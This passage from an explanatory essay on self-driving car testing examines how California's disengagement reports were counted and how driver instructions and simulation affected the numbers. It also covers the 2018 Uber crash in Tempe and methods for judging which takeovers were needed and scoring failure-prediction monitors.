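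Outsiders knew even less about how Cruise counted takeovers. For 2020, Waymo and Cruise each reported roughly one disengagement per 30,000 miles, but Templeton writes that only Waymo had given details of its method. Cruise may have counted the same way and had equally capable cars, or it may have arrived at a similar rate by counting a larger or smaller share of its takeovers than Waymo did.

Templeton writes in 4brad's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* that Apple reported every type of disengagement, including ordinary software warnings, during the first half of the 2018 reporting year. In the second half, it began to track only significant ones and reported much better numbers. Apple's rate for the whole year therefore combines two definitions, and the improvement within the year does not show that the car got better.

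Tesla was one of seven companies required to file a first report by January 2016. For 2020, Templeton notes, it reported no autonomous test miles in California, even though it was testing a product called "full self-driving". Tesla classed the product as driver assistance, which the rules do not cover. Templeton accepts that this label probably fits customers trying the software, but he doubts that it fits Tesla's own engineers testing a system that the company hopes will eventually drive by itself.

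A few years earlier, Uber had similarly argued to the DMV that its cars were only driver-assistance vehicles as long as a safety driver sat in them. According to Templeton, the DMV rejected this and threatened to take the cars' licenses away. The dispute was over whether to classify a prototype by what it can safely do today or by what its developer is building. If classification depended on current abilities, almost any prototype with a safety driver could avoid reporting, since the driver is there because the system cannot yet be trusted alone.

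### Ten takeovers, three totals

The choice of rule can change how many takeovers a company reports. In an invented example, a test car drives 1,000 miles, its driver takes over ten times, and three companies each count those ten events by a different rule.

One company reports every disengagement, as Apple reportedly did in early 2018. A second counts every fault the software reports and trusts the driver's judgment about which takeovers were made for safety. A third uses an approach similar to Waymo's, counting faults that demand an immediate handover and driver takeovers where a simulated replay predicts a collision or a traffic violation.

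| Takeover | Report everything | Trust the driver | Check by replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup computer loses contact with the main one, and the car hands over at once | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| A rounding error looks like a wrong position, and the car hands over at once | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| A sensor needs calibrating, and the car asks the driver to take over when convenient | Counted | Counted | No |
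| The driver brakes for a pedestrian; replay predicts a collision | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| The driver stops the car at a red light on an empty street; replay predicts that it would have driven through | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| The driver brakes for a cyclist; replay shows that the car would have stopped | Counted | Counted | No |
| The driver steers away from a drifting truck; replay shows that the car would have moved over | Counted | Counted | No |
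| The car hesitates at a junction, and the driver goes ahead to let others pass | Counted | No | No |
| The driver leaves the mapped area on the way to a garage | Counted | No | No |
| The driver's shift ends | Counted | No | No |
| **Total** | **10** | **7** | **4** |
| **Started by the system** | **3 (30%)** | **3 (43%)** | **2 (50%)** |

The definition clearly excludes the end of a shift, so the company that reports everything is reporting too much. Choosing between the other two is harder. Trusting the driver makes sense if "requires" depends on what the driver knew, and checking by replay makes sense if it depends on what would have happened without the takeover. If the company that checks by replay counted only predicted collisions, it would leave out the red light and its total would be three, even though running a red light is not safe operation.

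The bottom row could mislead anyone who used the reports to assess monitors. The car and its monitors are the same, but the system started 30% of the takeovers in one report and 50% in the report from the company that checks by replay. That company's monitors seem to catch a larger share of the trouble because it removed a larger share of the drivers' takeovers than of the alarms.

Replay also leaves the rounding error in the count, because the company uses it only to find needless takeovers by drivers.

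Suppose a company meets these ten events in each half of the year, but reports everything until June and checks by replay from July. Its published count falls from ten to four, which looks like a 60% improvement even though the car hasn't changed. The count could have fallen even if half the alarms had become false in the meantime.

### What lay outside the reports

California's testing rules required the disengagement reports. A separate deployment permit covers operation by the public and allows a company to charge for rides. Companies could not charge passengers in test vehicles, so paid service ran under deployment permits and produced no disengagement reports. A successful developer's most mature software could therefore disappear from the record when it began to carry paying passengers. AB 3061, a bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session, would have required disengagement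 reports during both testing and deployment from 31 July 2025.

Companies also didn't have to report testing on private roads, in simulation or in other states, according to The Verge Today. Waymo drove about six million miles on public roads in 2018, but its California report for that year covered only 1.2 million, roughly a fifth. By then it had also driven more than seven billion miles in simulation. *Experts*, Consumer Watchdog's summary of press coverage, quotes a description of the state's data as "a small glimpse into a small part" of what companies were doing.

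A company could also keep early faults out of its California report by testing elsewhere first. If it tested a new release on a private track and in Arizona until the worst faults were gone, its report would cover only the mature version. A rival that did all its early testing in San Francisco would look worse, even if its cars were equally good by the end of the year. Templeton observes that Waymo had been moving much of its testing out of California by 2020, while Aurora drove only about 12,000 miles in the state and claimed to do most of its work in simulation.

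Heavy trucks were missing from the California reports for another reason. The DMV's 2017 proposal describes a ban on testing vehicles with a gross weight of 10,001 pounds or more, so the reports did not cover the faults that make a heavy truck pull onto the shoulder.

From the start, the DMV's 2014 rules excluded driver assistance systems, meaning those that cannot drive without a person's active control or monitoring. The DMV later defined the boundary using SAE Level 3. Companies therefore did not have to report takeovers from lane-keeping systems, even though these may show how well a monitor detected that the lane lines had disappeared.

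Even within a covered test, a vehicle could handle a failure without a clear disengagement. The DMV's 2018 revision extended the definition of disengagement to driverless vehicles, for cases where the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public requires that the technology be deactivated. But a driverless car stays in autonomous mode while it pulls over after detecting a fault, or while it waits for advice from remote assistance. On a literal reading, a company could leave both events out of its report, even when a monitor had worked well.

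California's disengagement reports would not have included the school bus passings in Austin, because they took place in Texas. The cars also continued in autonomous mode, so there was no deactivation to count.

### Did the old rule cover every deactivation?

When the California DMV abolished the reports, its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) described the old rule much more broadly, as requiring companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The agency argued that such reports offered little insight into safety and that a count of system failures would be more useful.

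The text of the old rule does not support the view that companies had to report every deactivation. A deactivation counted only after a detected failure or when safety required it, and these conditions would have had no purpose if every deactivation counted. The DMV also explained in 2014 that routine deactivations did not count. For example, a driver taking over at the end of a shift is routine and meets neither condition.

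The word "precautionary" is easier to defend. If "requires" refers to what a reasonable driver could know at the time, some takeovers that later proved unnecessary met the definition. This is why the company that trusts the driver in the example would report the takeovers for the cyclist and the drifting truck. But this reading covers only precautions that seemed necessary at the time, and a driver may also take over out of vague unease.

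The California DMV's attempt to rewrite the rule is further evidence that the existing version did not cover every deactivation, since most of the additions would otherwise have been unnecessary. The DMV's *Express Terms* proposed to count any deactivation that the test driver considered appropriate, whatever simulations predicted about a crash. It would also have counted minimal risk maneuvers as a separate category.

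The California DMV received many written comments on its 2025 proposals and held a hearing in San Francisco on 10 June, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025). It then dropped both its proposed rewrite of the reporting rule and the old reports. Commenters had warned about over-reporting of routine deactivations, and the agency's later description may reflect that debate more than the rule in force since 2014. Even the rewrite exempted expected disengagements during planned tests and at the geographic edge of the operational design domain, so it would not have covered every deactivation either.

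If the DMV's description were accurate, the old reports would mean that Waymo's cars left autonomous mode only 124 times in 635,868 miles in 2016, but Waymo put the number in the many thousands.

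## The safety driver as a detector, and the incentives around the count

Even if Waymo had reported all of its many thousands of switch-offs, the total would have depended partly on its safety drivers. Like a monitor, a safety driver looks for trouble and responds to it, and makes the same two kinds of error. Taking over when nothing needs a response is a false alarm, and letting a hazard pass without a timely takeover is a miss. False alarms raise a company's count and misses lower it, so the count can change without any change in the car.

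### Why drivers take over early

Companies would rather their drivers take over too early than too late, and Waymo's instruction to take over at any doubt was not unusual. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) write in *Autonomous Vehicles* that test drivers in the first round of California reports had orders to take control as often as they felt necessary. Templeton writes in 4brad that safety drivers are trained to switch the system off if they feel at all uncomfortable.

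Kyle Vogt, co-founder and chief technology officer of the developer Cruise, wrote in January 2020 that its drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to others on the road, or out of caution when the car could have coped. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* quotes him comparing this to a back-seat passenger's urge to grab the wheel. GM Authority quotes him as adding that even a well-trained and attentive person can hardly avoid touching the wheel in sufficiently complex traffic.

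An early takeover is usually harmless, but it can contribute to a collision. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) describes a Waymo test car in Mountain View that was set to yield to a pedestrian but had not yet stopped. The driver took over as a precaution and braked, and a car changing lanes behind the Waymo rear-ended it. Because the driver took over, no one can know whether the Waymo would have stopped in time by itself or hit the pedestrian.

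A company can also set blanket rules, such as driving manually past every school at closing time or whenever a siren is near. These takeovers show nothing about the car, because the driver acts before the system or its monitors can succeed or fail. Such a rule also takes some of the hardest scenes out of the test. If the company later drops it, the routine takeovers stop but the car has to handle those scenes itself, so the count could rise or fall.

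### What reaction times measure

Until the 2018 revision, California's reports included the time from the alert until the driver had control. Dixit and colleagues could use exact times from only two companies, since the others gave upper bounds such as "less than one second". For alerts after a system failure, the average was 0.83 seconds in 165 cases at Google and 0.84 seconds in 487 cases at Mercedes-Benz. Banerjee and colleagues added a second year of reports and more companies, and found an average of 0.85 seconds. Their data included a Volkswagen entry of nearly four hours, which they suspected was a mistake.

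*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) gives average driver reaction times of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds across three studies. The studies drew on overlapping sets of reports, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Reaction times also varied widely. At Mercedes-Benz, the standard deviation was 0.90 seconds, more than the average itself, so some drivers must have taken several times as long as others.

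Dinges and Durisek (2019) compared the reaction times in the California reports with those in braking studies, where car drivers averaged 1.13 seconds and motorcyclists 0.60. But someone braking for a hazard usually has to notice it first. The California times were measured from when the alert sounded, and a test driver may already have been holding both hands just above the wheel.

The reported time therefore covers only the second of three steps. The monitor has to detect the problem, the driver has to respond to the alert, and the car has to slow down or swerve. Suppose a pedestrian steps out four seconds ahead of a car. If the monitor takes 2.5 seconds to raise the alarm and the driver takes 0.85 seconds to assume control, 0.65 seconds remain for braking. If the monitor takes only half a second, 2.65 seconds remain. The company would report 0.85 seconds in both cases, even though the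 alarm came too late in the first.

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that safety drivers must be as alert as the drivers of ordinary cars, because the monitor's detection time and the driver's reaction time must fit into one short window. Their crash cases support this better than the averages do. As the researchers acknowledge, the averages come from people whose job was to pay attention. They also include only events where an alert prompted the driver to act. The reports don't measure how often the same drivers would have noticed a hazard without an alert.

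### Trust and vigilance

Dixit and colleagues looked for signs of drivers' trust in the same reports. They found that months with more system-initiated takeovers per mile also had more driver-initiated ones, with a correlation of 0.73, and took this to mean that drivers who had seen the system fail became quicker to step in. But a difficult route or a bad software release would raise both rates with no change in trust. Also, only Google and Mercedes-Benz reported the two types separately, and Mercedes-Benz's overall rate was hundreds of times Google's, so pooling their months can produce a strong correlation even if the two rates are unrelated within each company.

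Reaction times also rose slightly as the miles accumulated, which both groups of researchers read as growing trust or declining alertness. Banerjee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 at Waymo and 0.11 at Mercedes-Benz, so mileage accounts for less than 4% of the variation in reaction times at Waymo and about 1% at Mercedes-Benz. Drivers may also have learned that many of the alerts were not urgent.

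The better evidence on vigilance comes from outside California's reports. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed it after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), cites research on air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial plants. In all of these, people who supervised an automated system tended to stop watching it closely, which researchers call automation complacency. They also detected failures less well when failures were rare.

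If safety drivers behave the same way, they will miss a larger share of hazards as the software improves. Suppose a car produces 100 hazards in 100,000 miles, and its drivers take over for 98 of them and miss 2. A year later the car produces only 20 hazards, but the drivers have relaxed and miss 15% of them, so they take over 17 times and miss 3. The takeover count has fallen by more than four fifths, but the number of unhandled hazards has risen.

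### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a lit road in Tempe at about 44 miles an hour, with one safety driver on board. It hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. NTSB investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the driver.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
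|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside its path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | The system sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | It recognizes an emergency and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
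| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The driver's steering switches the system off | Takes the wheel |

The sensors had been detecting her for more than five seconds. But each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

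Uber added the one-second delay because its engineers feared that the system would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. In an emergency, the car waited while the system checked the hazard again or the driver took over. If Uber's maximum permitted braking could still prevent the crash after that second, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently, without braking hard to soften the impact. Uber relied on the driver to act during the delay, but gave her no signal that it had begun. According to the NTSB, the company also expected drivers in such an emergency to step in only if a collision was truly imminent, and not because the system had misclassified something.

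The driver was not watching the road. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond, but this driver had about one second.

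About 19 minutes before the crash, the same driver received an alert that the system was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, tagged the event on a tablet and switched the system back on. A takeover log would include that event as a successful handover, but it would not include the 23 times she looked down in roughly the last three minutes before the crash.

The alert and the takeover both came too late to help, so the monitor and the driver both missed the hazard. In the capture-recapture table, it belongs in the cell for hazards that neither observer detected. That cell is normally blank, and this hazard became known only because somebody died.

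The two misses were not independent either. Uber restricted the system because it assumed the driver was watching, and the driver apparently looked away because she assumed the system was working. If a monitor and a driver each miss 10% of hazards independently, they will both miss 1% of them. When each relies on the other, the share missed by both can be much closer to 10%.

The car, a Volvo, had a third detector, its own collision warning and automatic braking system. Uber disabled it in autonomous mode because the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize between two sets of commands. In simulations that assumed perfect sensors, Volvo found that its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. A driver who reacted in 0.85 seconds would have had 1.65 seconds left to brake or steer. With no response from the driver, the automatic braking avoided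 the collision in 17 of the 20 simulated variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Uber could have measured how well its drivers were watching the road. All of its test cars had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and mostly after somebody reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy. Because they checked so few recordings, that count is weak evidence of how common the problem was. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings, although she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. A second person in the car might have noticed both the phone and the pedestrian, but Uber had stopped assigning one about five months before the crash.

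Uber later removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's systems switched on and put two people back in each car. It reported no increase in false alarms. This is only moderately reassuring about the original trade-off, because Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop.

### One car under three sets of instructions

The instructions given to safety drivers can change the disengagement count as much as a new software release can. In this invented example, the same car drives 10,000 miles under each of three policies and meets the same situations every time. Under "when in doubt", drivers take over as soon as they feel uneasy. Under "crash likely", they wait until they expect a collision. Under "doubt plus rules", they take over when uneasy and also near every school and siren.

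| Situation | Occasions | When in doubt | Crash likely | Doubt plus rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car is on course to hit something | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| The car is about to break a traffic rule | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| The car seems late to react but would cope | 30 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| A school or siren is near, and the car has no problem | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **Takeovers** | **60** | **20** | **10** | **40** |
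| **Miles per takeover** | | **500** | **1,000** | **250** |
| **Hazards the driver missed** | | **0** | **4** | **0** |

If the company starts with the "when in doubt" policy and reports every takeover made for safety, switching to "crash likely" halves its count and switching to "doubt plus rules" doubles it. Drivers miss hazards only under the policy with the best published rate, and in one of those cases the car was about to hit something.

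Like the choice of reporting rule, the instructions affect how good the monitors look. If the system starts another ten takeovers under each policy, its share of the total ranges from 20% to 50%, even though the monitors are the same.

Inattention can produce a similar apparent improvement. If drivers following "when in doubt" looked away a third of the time and noticed nothing while looking away, they would take over about 13 times instead of 20, and the car would appear to go 750 miles between takeovers instead of 500. An outsider who sees a falling count can't tell whether the software got better, the company asked its drivers to wait longer, or the drivers stopped watching. Dated copies of the instructions and a sample of the in-cabin video would help distinguish these explanations, but California didn't require companies to report either.

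### Who wanted a low number

A lower disengagement count helped a company with both journalists and critics of the industry. The DMV published each company's miles and disengagements, and journalists calculated miles per disengagement. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, ranked the companies by this figure and called Waymo and Cruise "the leaders in the clubhouse". Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, counted Waymo's 124 disengagements in 2016 as 124 failures and argued that the technology was not ready for roads without a person behind the wheel.

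Philip Koopman, who researches the safety of automated vehicles, argues that this arrangement penalizes caution. A company that trains its drivers to take over sooner will report more disengagements, even though its testing has become safer. A company that starts testing in rain will also report more, even though its car may be improving. Competing companies then have a reason to intervene a little less in borderline cases. In Koopman's hypothetical example, a test car is about to run a red light late at night, and the driver sees no cross traffic and lets the car continue to keep the company's count down.

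In 2020, Chris Urmson, chief executive of Aurora and a former head of Google's self-driving team, said that measuring companies by disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive", according to Claims Journal. He worried that drivers would feel pressure and hesitate when they should act.

Choosing easier roads would also lower the count, without anyone in the car taking a risk. Stanford CIS's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy* quotes Bryant Walker Smith, an expert on self-driving cars, as saying that if he wanted to look better, he would drive "a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and do his real testing elsewhere. A commentary by the law firm Fenwick, *Autonomous vehicle reporting data is driving AV innovation right off the road*, makes the same criticism and adds that the measure favours road miles over simulation, although developers may learn more from simulation.

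The need for funding could strengthen all of these incentives. Some analysts valued Waymo at more than $100 billion in early 2020, and Koopman suggests that a company's next round of funding might depend on its disengagement rate, though he names no investor who set that condition.

### How much of this is documented

The rankings are on record. Templeton also documents that Apple changed how it counted disengagements partway through 2018, but he does not say that Apple did so to improve its ranking. According to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, other critics complained that the state's definition allowed companies to withhold some events.

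Vogt's post is the closest thing to testimony that companies chose easy routes. He stated as fact that they chose their demonstration routes carefully, avoided areas with many cyclists and pedestrians, and limited the car's maneuvers "all in order to limit the number of disengagements". As a founder of Cruise, he was in a position to know. But he was describing demonstration rides, named no company, and had an interest in the comparison because Cruise did all its California testing on the difficult streets of San Francisco. Smith's remark about freeway miles was conditional and accused nobody.

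The evidence that drivers intervened late to keep the disengagement count low is weaker still. Urmson and Koopman both describe an incentive to do so, but Koopman says he is not accusing companies of acting on it. The Tempe crash is not an example either. The NTSB traced the delayed braking to fear of false alarms, and the driver's lapse to her phone and Uber's poor oversight. Claims Journal also lists Arizona among the states that attracted testing partly because they had no disclosure requirements. However, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that drivers don't hold back, because if a driver does so and nothing goes wrong, the takeover log has no entry and outsiders would rarely hear of it.

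### The companies' objections and the replies

When the figures for 2019 came out in February 2020, Waymo said the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system's capabilities and did not distinguish Waymo from its competitors. A year earlier, it had presented its rate as a sign that its cars were improving. Vogt called the reports "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV", and Urmson said that using the rate as a benchmark of progress was misguided.

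The DMV largely agreed about the limits. Its spokesman, Marty Greenstein, said the reports "are not intended to compare one company with another", because companies had different goals and tested in different places and conditions. This answers the charge that the state had designed a bad ranking, but not Koopman's objection, because drivers and managers respond to how people use a number, whatever its publisher intended.

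The critics were also the companies that supplied the data. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in vehicle autonomy, told Claims Journal that some of the objections were valid but others seemed "disingenuous", because companies were not explaining the circumstances of each disengagement well enough. The companies could have published their driver instructions or the number of takeovers they left out without waiting for the DMV to ask. But Waymo and Cruise had the best rates among the leading testers that year, and both had improved, so they were not simply complaining about a bad result.

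The companies also had no replacement ready for the reports, which Claims Journal described as the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public. Vogt promised a statistically sound comparison with human drivers, but only once Cruise's cars were ready for deployment. In the meantime, he suggested, regulators could review large amounts of raw video. Urmson wanted the DMV and other agencies to talk regularly with developers. Either arrangement might have taught regulators more about monitors than a yearly count, but the public would have learned less.

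Pete Kelly, managing director of the research firm LMC Automotive, wanted policymakers to spell out when a safety driver should and should not take over. A common rule would make the counts easier to compare, but any rule limiting when drivers may intervene would recreate the danger that Urmson and Koopman describe. It would be safer to let drivers take over whenever they are uneasy, and to work out afterwards which takeovers were necessary.

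## Deciding which takeovers were needed, and scoring alarms against them

If drivers may take over whenever they are uneasy, analysts have to decide afterwards which takeovers were needed. They can use counterfactual simulation to estimate what would have happened without the takeover, as Google did for its first California report, or they can ask people to judge the recordings. Once each takeover is labeled as needed or not, they can check whether a monitor's alarms came before the needed ones.

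### Replaying a takeover without the driver

In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, who work at Waymo, explain how the company replays takeovers from its test drives. The simulation starts from the car's logged position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the driver took over. The driving software then receives the recorded sensor data and continues without intervention. Schwall and colleagues used the software version that was in the car at the time, because Waymo's engineers had learned from these same takeovers while improving the newer software, so its results could have been misleading.

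The analysts then check whether the simulated car overlaps with another road user in the recording at any moment. An overlap does not prove that the two would have collided. Suppose a test car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian won't cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation, the test car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind drives through it, because the driver behind had no reason to brake in the real event.

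In such cases, the analysts replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of human behavior. The modeled driver of a following car brakes or swerves after a response time, within the limits of what people and cars can do. Waymo has separate models for trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and calibrated them on recorded human collisions and near-collisions.

If the vehicles still touch, the analysts estimate the severity from the object involved, the impact speed and the angle. They rate it using the severity classes in ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics. S0 means no injury is expected, S1 starts at a 10% chance of at least a minor injury, and S3 covers possible critical injuries.

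### Waymo's 47 contacts around Phoenix

Schwall and colleagues applied this method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with safety drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. They added 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020. The roads had speed limits of up to 45 miles an hour. The count includes every contact, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

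| Severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 14 | 16 |
| S1, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
| S1, airbag deployed in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| S2 or S3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **18** | **29** |

Two of the 29 simulated contacts also happened in reality, even though the driver took over. The simulation predicted a harder impact without the takeover. In the other 27 cases, the driver apparently prevented a contact.

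Schwall and colleagues count every switch-off of automated driving as a disengagement, a much wider definition than California's, and report that more than 99.9% of them led to no simulated contact. The 29 simulated contacts were therefore less than 0.1% of the total, which implies that Waymo's cars had more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. Simulated contacts came once every 210,000 miles. An analyst who treats every disengagement as a failure would thus calculate a failure rate more than a thousand times higher than one who treats only simulated contacts as failures.

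Neither count is the number of needed takeovers, because a driver may also have prevented a near miss or a traffic violation. Waymo checks its replays for near misses too, but the study counts only contacts. Templeton notes on 4brad that Waymo had one contact, real or simulated, per 130,000 miles around Phoenix, but reported one disengagement per 30,000 miles or so in California in 2020. He infers that Waymo probably used a different measure for its California reports. Otherwise, driving in places like San Francisco would have to be that much harder.

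A simulated contact doesn't show that a monitor missed anything either. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down Waymo's lane at night. The simulated Waymo detected it, braked fully and stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 miles an hour. In another, the software predicted that a tractor-trailer would run a stop sign and slowed from 44 to 31 miles an hour before the impact. The system detected both hazards but could not avoid the collisions. Four other cases look more like mistakes by the software, because the simulated Waymo was turning right when it collided with a vehicle that was trying to pass it on that side. The study does not report any alarms. To find out which of the 29 simulated contacts were misses, Waymo would have to run its monitors in the same replays and log when each alarm sounded.

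### Where a replay can give the wrong answer

The wrong-way collision depends on an assumption about the other driver. Schwall and colleagues judged from the circumstances that this person was badly impaired or tired, so they kept the other car on its recorded path, though an alert driver might have swerved.

In more ordinary cases, the outcome depends on the behavior model, and Waymo's models for this study always produced the same response to the same situation. Suppose a simulated test car brakes to a stop from 15 meters per second (34 miles an hour), with another car 18 meters behind at the same speed. If both brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by the speed multiplied by the second driver's response time. The second car therefore stops in time if its driver responds within 18 / 15 = 1.2 seconds.

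Suppose that, without a takeover, a collision is avoided only if a driver responds within 1.2 seconds, and that 30% of real drivers take longer. Then 100 such takeovers prevent about 30 collisions. A simulation with a fixed response time of 1.0 second labels all 100 as unnecessary, while one with a fixed time of 1.5 seconds labels all 100 as needed. A probabilistic model would give each takeover a 30% chance of having been needed. Schwall and colleagues chose fixed responses for simplicity and suggest probabilities as a possible improvement.

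The recorded sensor data can also give the software the wrong view of the street, because the sensors recorded it from the safety driver's path and the simulated car may take a different one. If the driver stopped behind a parked van, the recording may not show a child standing beyond it. Developers can generate artificial sensor data for the new viewpoint, but then the label also depends on how realistic that data is.

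These errors grow with every simulated second. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, measured this growth in a simple situation where a driver has just taken over from a driver-assistance system and keeps following the same car. They fitted a model of the driver's braking and tested it on drivers whose data they had not used for the fit. When the model also had to predict the movement of the car ahead, the median error in the gap between the cars was 0.39 meters over one second, 0.99 over three and 1.84 over five. Half the five-second errors were therefore at least 1.84 meters, which can turn a near miss into a contact. Waymo simulates only a few seconds, which limits the error but leaves out trouble that develops slowly.

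Waymo wrote the driving software, the behavior models and the rules for severity, and it has an interest in the result. Its behavior models are proprietary, so nobody outside the company can rerun a case with a driver who reacts more slowly. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the predicted collisions might not have happened, and that others the simulation ruled out might have happened if, for example, the other driver had been distracted. Small choices about response times can still together bias the results in the company's favor without anyone intending it, which is one reason to welcome California's 2026 ban on filtering reports by simulation.

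Calibrating the models on real collisions makes each simulated reaction more plausible, but the study includes no test of whether complete replays predict the right outcome. Engineers could run one by taking drives in which nobody intervened, cutting the log at some point, simulating the next few seconds and comparing the result with what actually happened. However, this would mostly test the models in ordinary traffic, and takeovers tend to happen in unusual traffic.

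The 18 real contacts cannot validate the simulated ones, because the two groups involved different types of collision. In 14 of the real contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Of the 29 simulated contacts, 14 were angled collisions with crossing or turning vehicles and nine were sideswipes. A safety driver can brake for a truck that runs a stop sign but can do little about a car approaching from behind. The drivers therefore prevented most of the collisions that Waymo could have used to check its simulations.

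### What people can judge from the recordings

Human reviewers can often tell why a driver took over without having to run a simulation. In 4brad, Templeton distinguishes five types of takeover: those that prevent a collision or violation, precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, responses to a software fault, courtesies to other traffic, and routine ones such as the end of a shift. A reviewer can usually recognize a courtesy or a shift change from the video, and the log should show a software fault. Telling a needed takeover from an unnecessary precaution is much harder, because the reviewer has to imagine what the car would have done. Human review therefore reduces the number of cases that need simulation but doesn't eliminate them.

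Wang and Zhou show how large this reduction can be. Their data set, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. These were ordinary cars with Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. Openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, either controlled the car or recorded while the manufacturer's system controlled it. Each clip covers the ten seconds before the assistance switched off and the ten seconds after.

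Simple rules first flagged turns, lane changes and stops at lights or signs. Reviewers then watched the video next to the vehicle data and kept only takeovers in which the driver had continued in the same lane or behind the same car. This left 6,206 takeovers, or 38%. The others involved a separate maneuver or were too unclear to judge. A driver who takes over to turn left is not responding to a failure, so counting every takeover as a failure would have misclassified a large part of this data set.

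The reviewers also looked at 749 takeovers that seemed critical for safety. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead, and in 82 another vehicle had suddenly cut in. In 97 of the rapid approaches, the vehicle ahead was plainly visible in the video but was missing, late or wrong in the car's own data. These are promising candidates for misses, because a monitor relying on that data would have received the same faulty information. Wang and Zhou could not tell whether a sensor or a later processing step was responsible.

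Wang and Zhou selected these 749 cases by screening for small safety margins, unusual vehicle motion and strong driver responses. A minor problem can therefore be included because a nervous driver braked hard, while the same problem with a calmer driver may be left out.

Reviewers also have to decide which moment to judge. Time to collision, a common measure of danger, is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is shrinking. In 78.5% of 2,031 takeovers where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. A reviewer who stops the video at the switch-off will therefore underestimate the danger in many cases, but after that point the video shows the person's driving, not the system's.

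Two careful reviewers may still disagree about whether a takeover was needed. For *BATON*, a related data set partly by the same researchers, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had an expert label 500 clips without seeing the labels assigned by automatic rules. The expert's labels matched the automatic ones in 96% of cases. But these labels were for visible actions such as braking or turning. Judging what would have happened without a takeover is harder, and knowing that the driver intervened may make the scene look more dangerous than it was. A developer could have two people label the same sample separately and publish how often they agree.

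### Turning labels into a score

Once the takeovers have labels, an analyst can test a failure predictor, a monitor that learns from past takeovers to warn of the next one. The analyst chooses a warning window, for example from ten seconds to two seconds before the takeover, and counts an alarm in that window as a detection. A later alarm leaves too little time to respond, and an earlier one may be unrelated to the takeover.

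The analyst also needs examples of uneventful driving, in which the predictor should raise no alarm. These should exclude the periods just before and after a takeover, when it is unclear whether an alarm would be correct. The analyst then scores the predictor on the share of takeovers it detects (its detection rate), its false alarms per hour, and its lead time, which is the time from the first alarm in the window to the takeover.

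Many studies report accuracy instead, the share of clips the predictor classified correctly. This figure depends heavily on the mix of clips. Suppose a developer tests a predictor on 1,000 ten-second clips from before takeovers and 1,000 uneventful ones, and it classifies 90% of each group correctly. It raises 900 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct.

Now the developer installs the predictor in a fleet that drives for 100 hours and has one takeover an hour. That makes 36,000 ten-second clips, of which 100 come before a takeover. The predictor catches 90 of these, but it also flags 10% of the other 35,900, which is 3,590 false alarms, or about 36 an hour. Only 90 of its 3,680 alarms, or 2.4%, are correct.

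The same calculation works for any predictor. If d is its detection rate, f the share of uneventful clips in which it raises an alarm, and r the share of all clips that come before a takeover, then

share of alarms that are correct = dr / (dr + f(1 − r))

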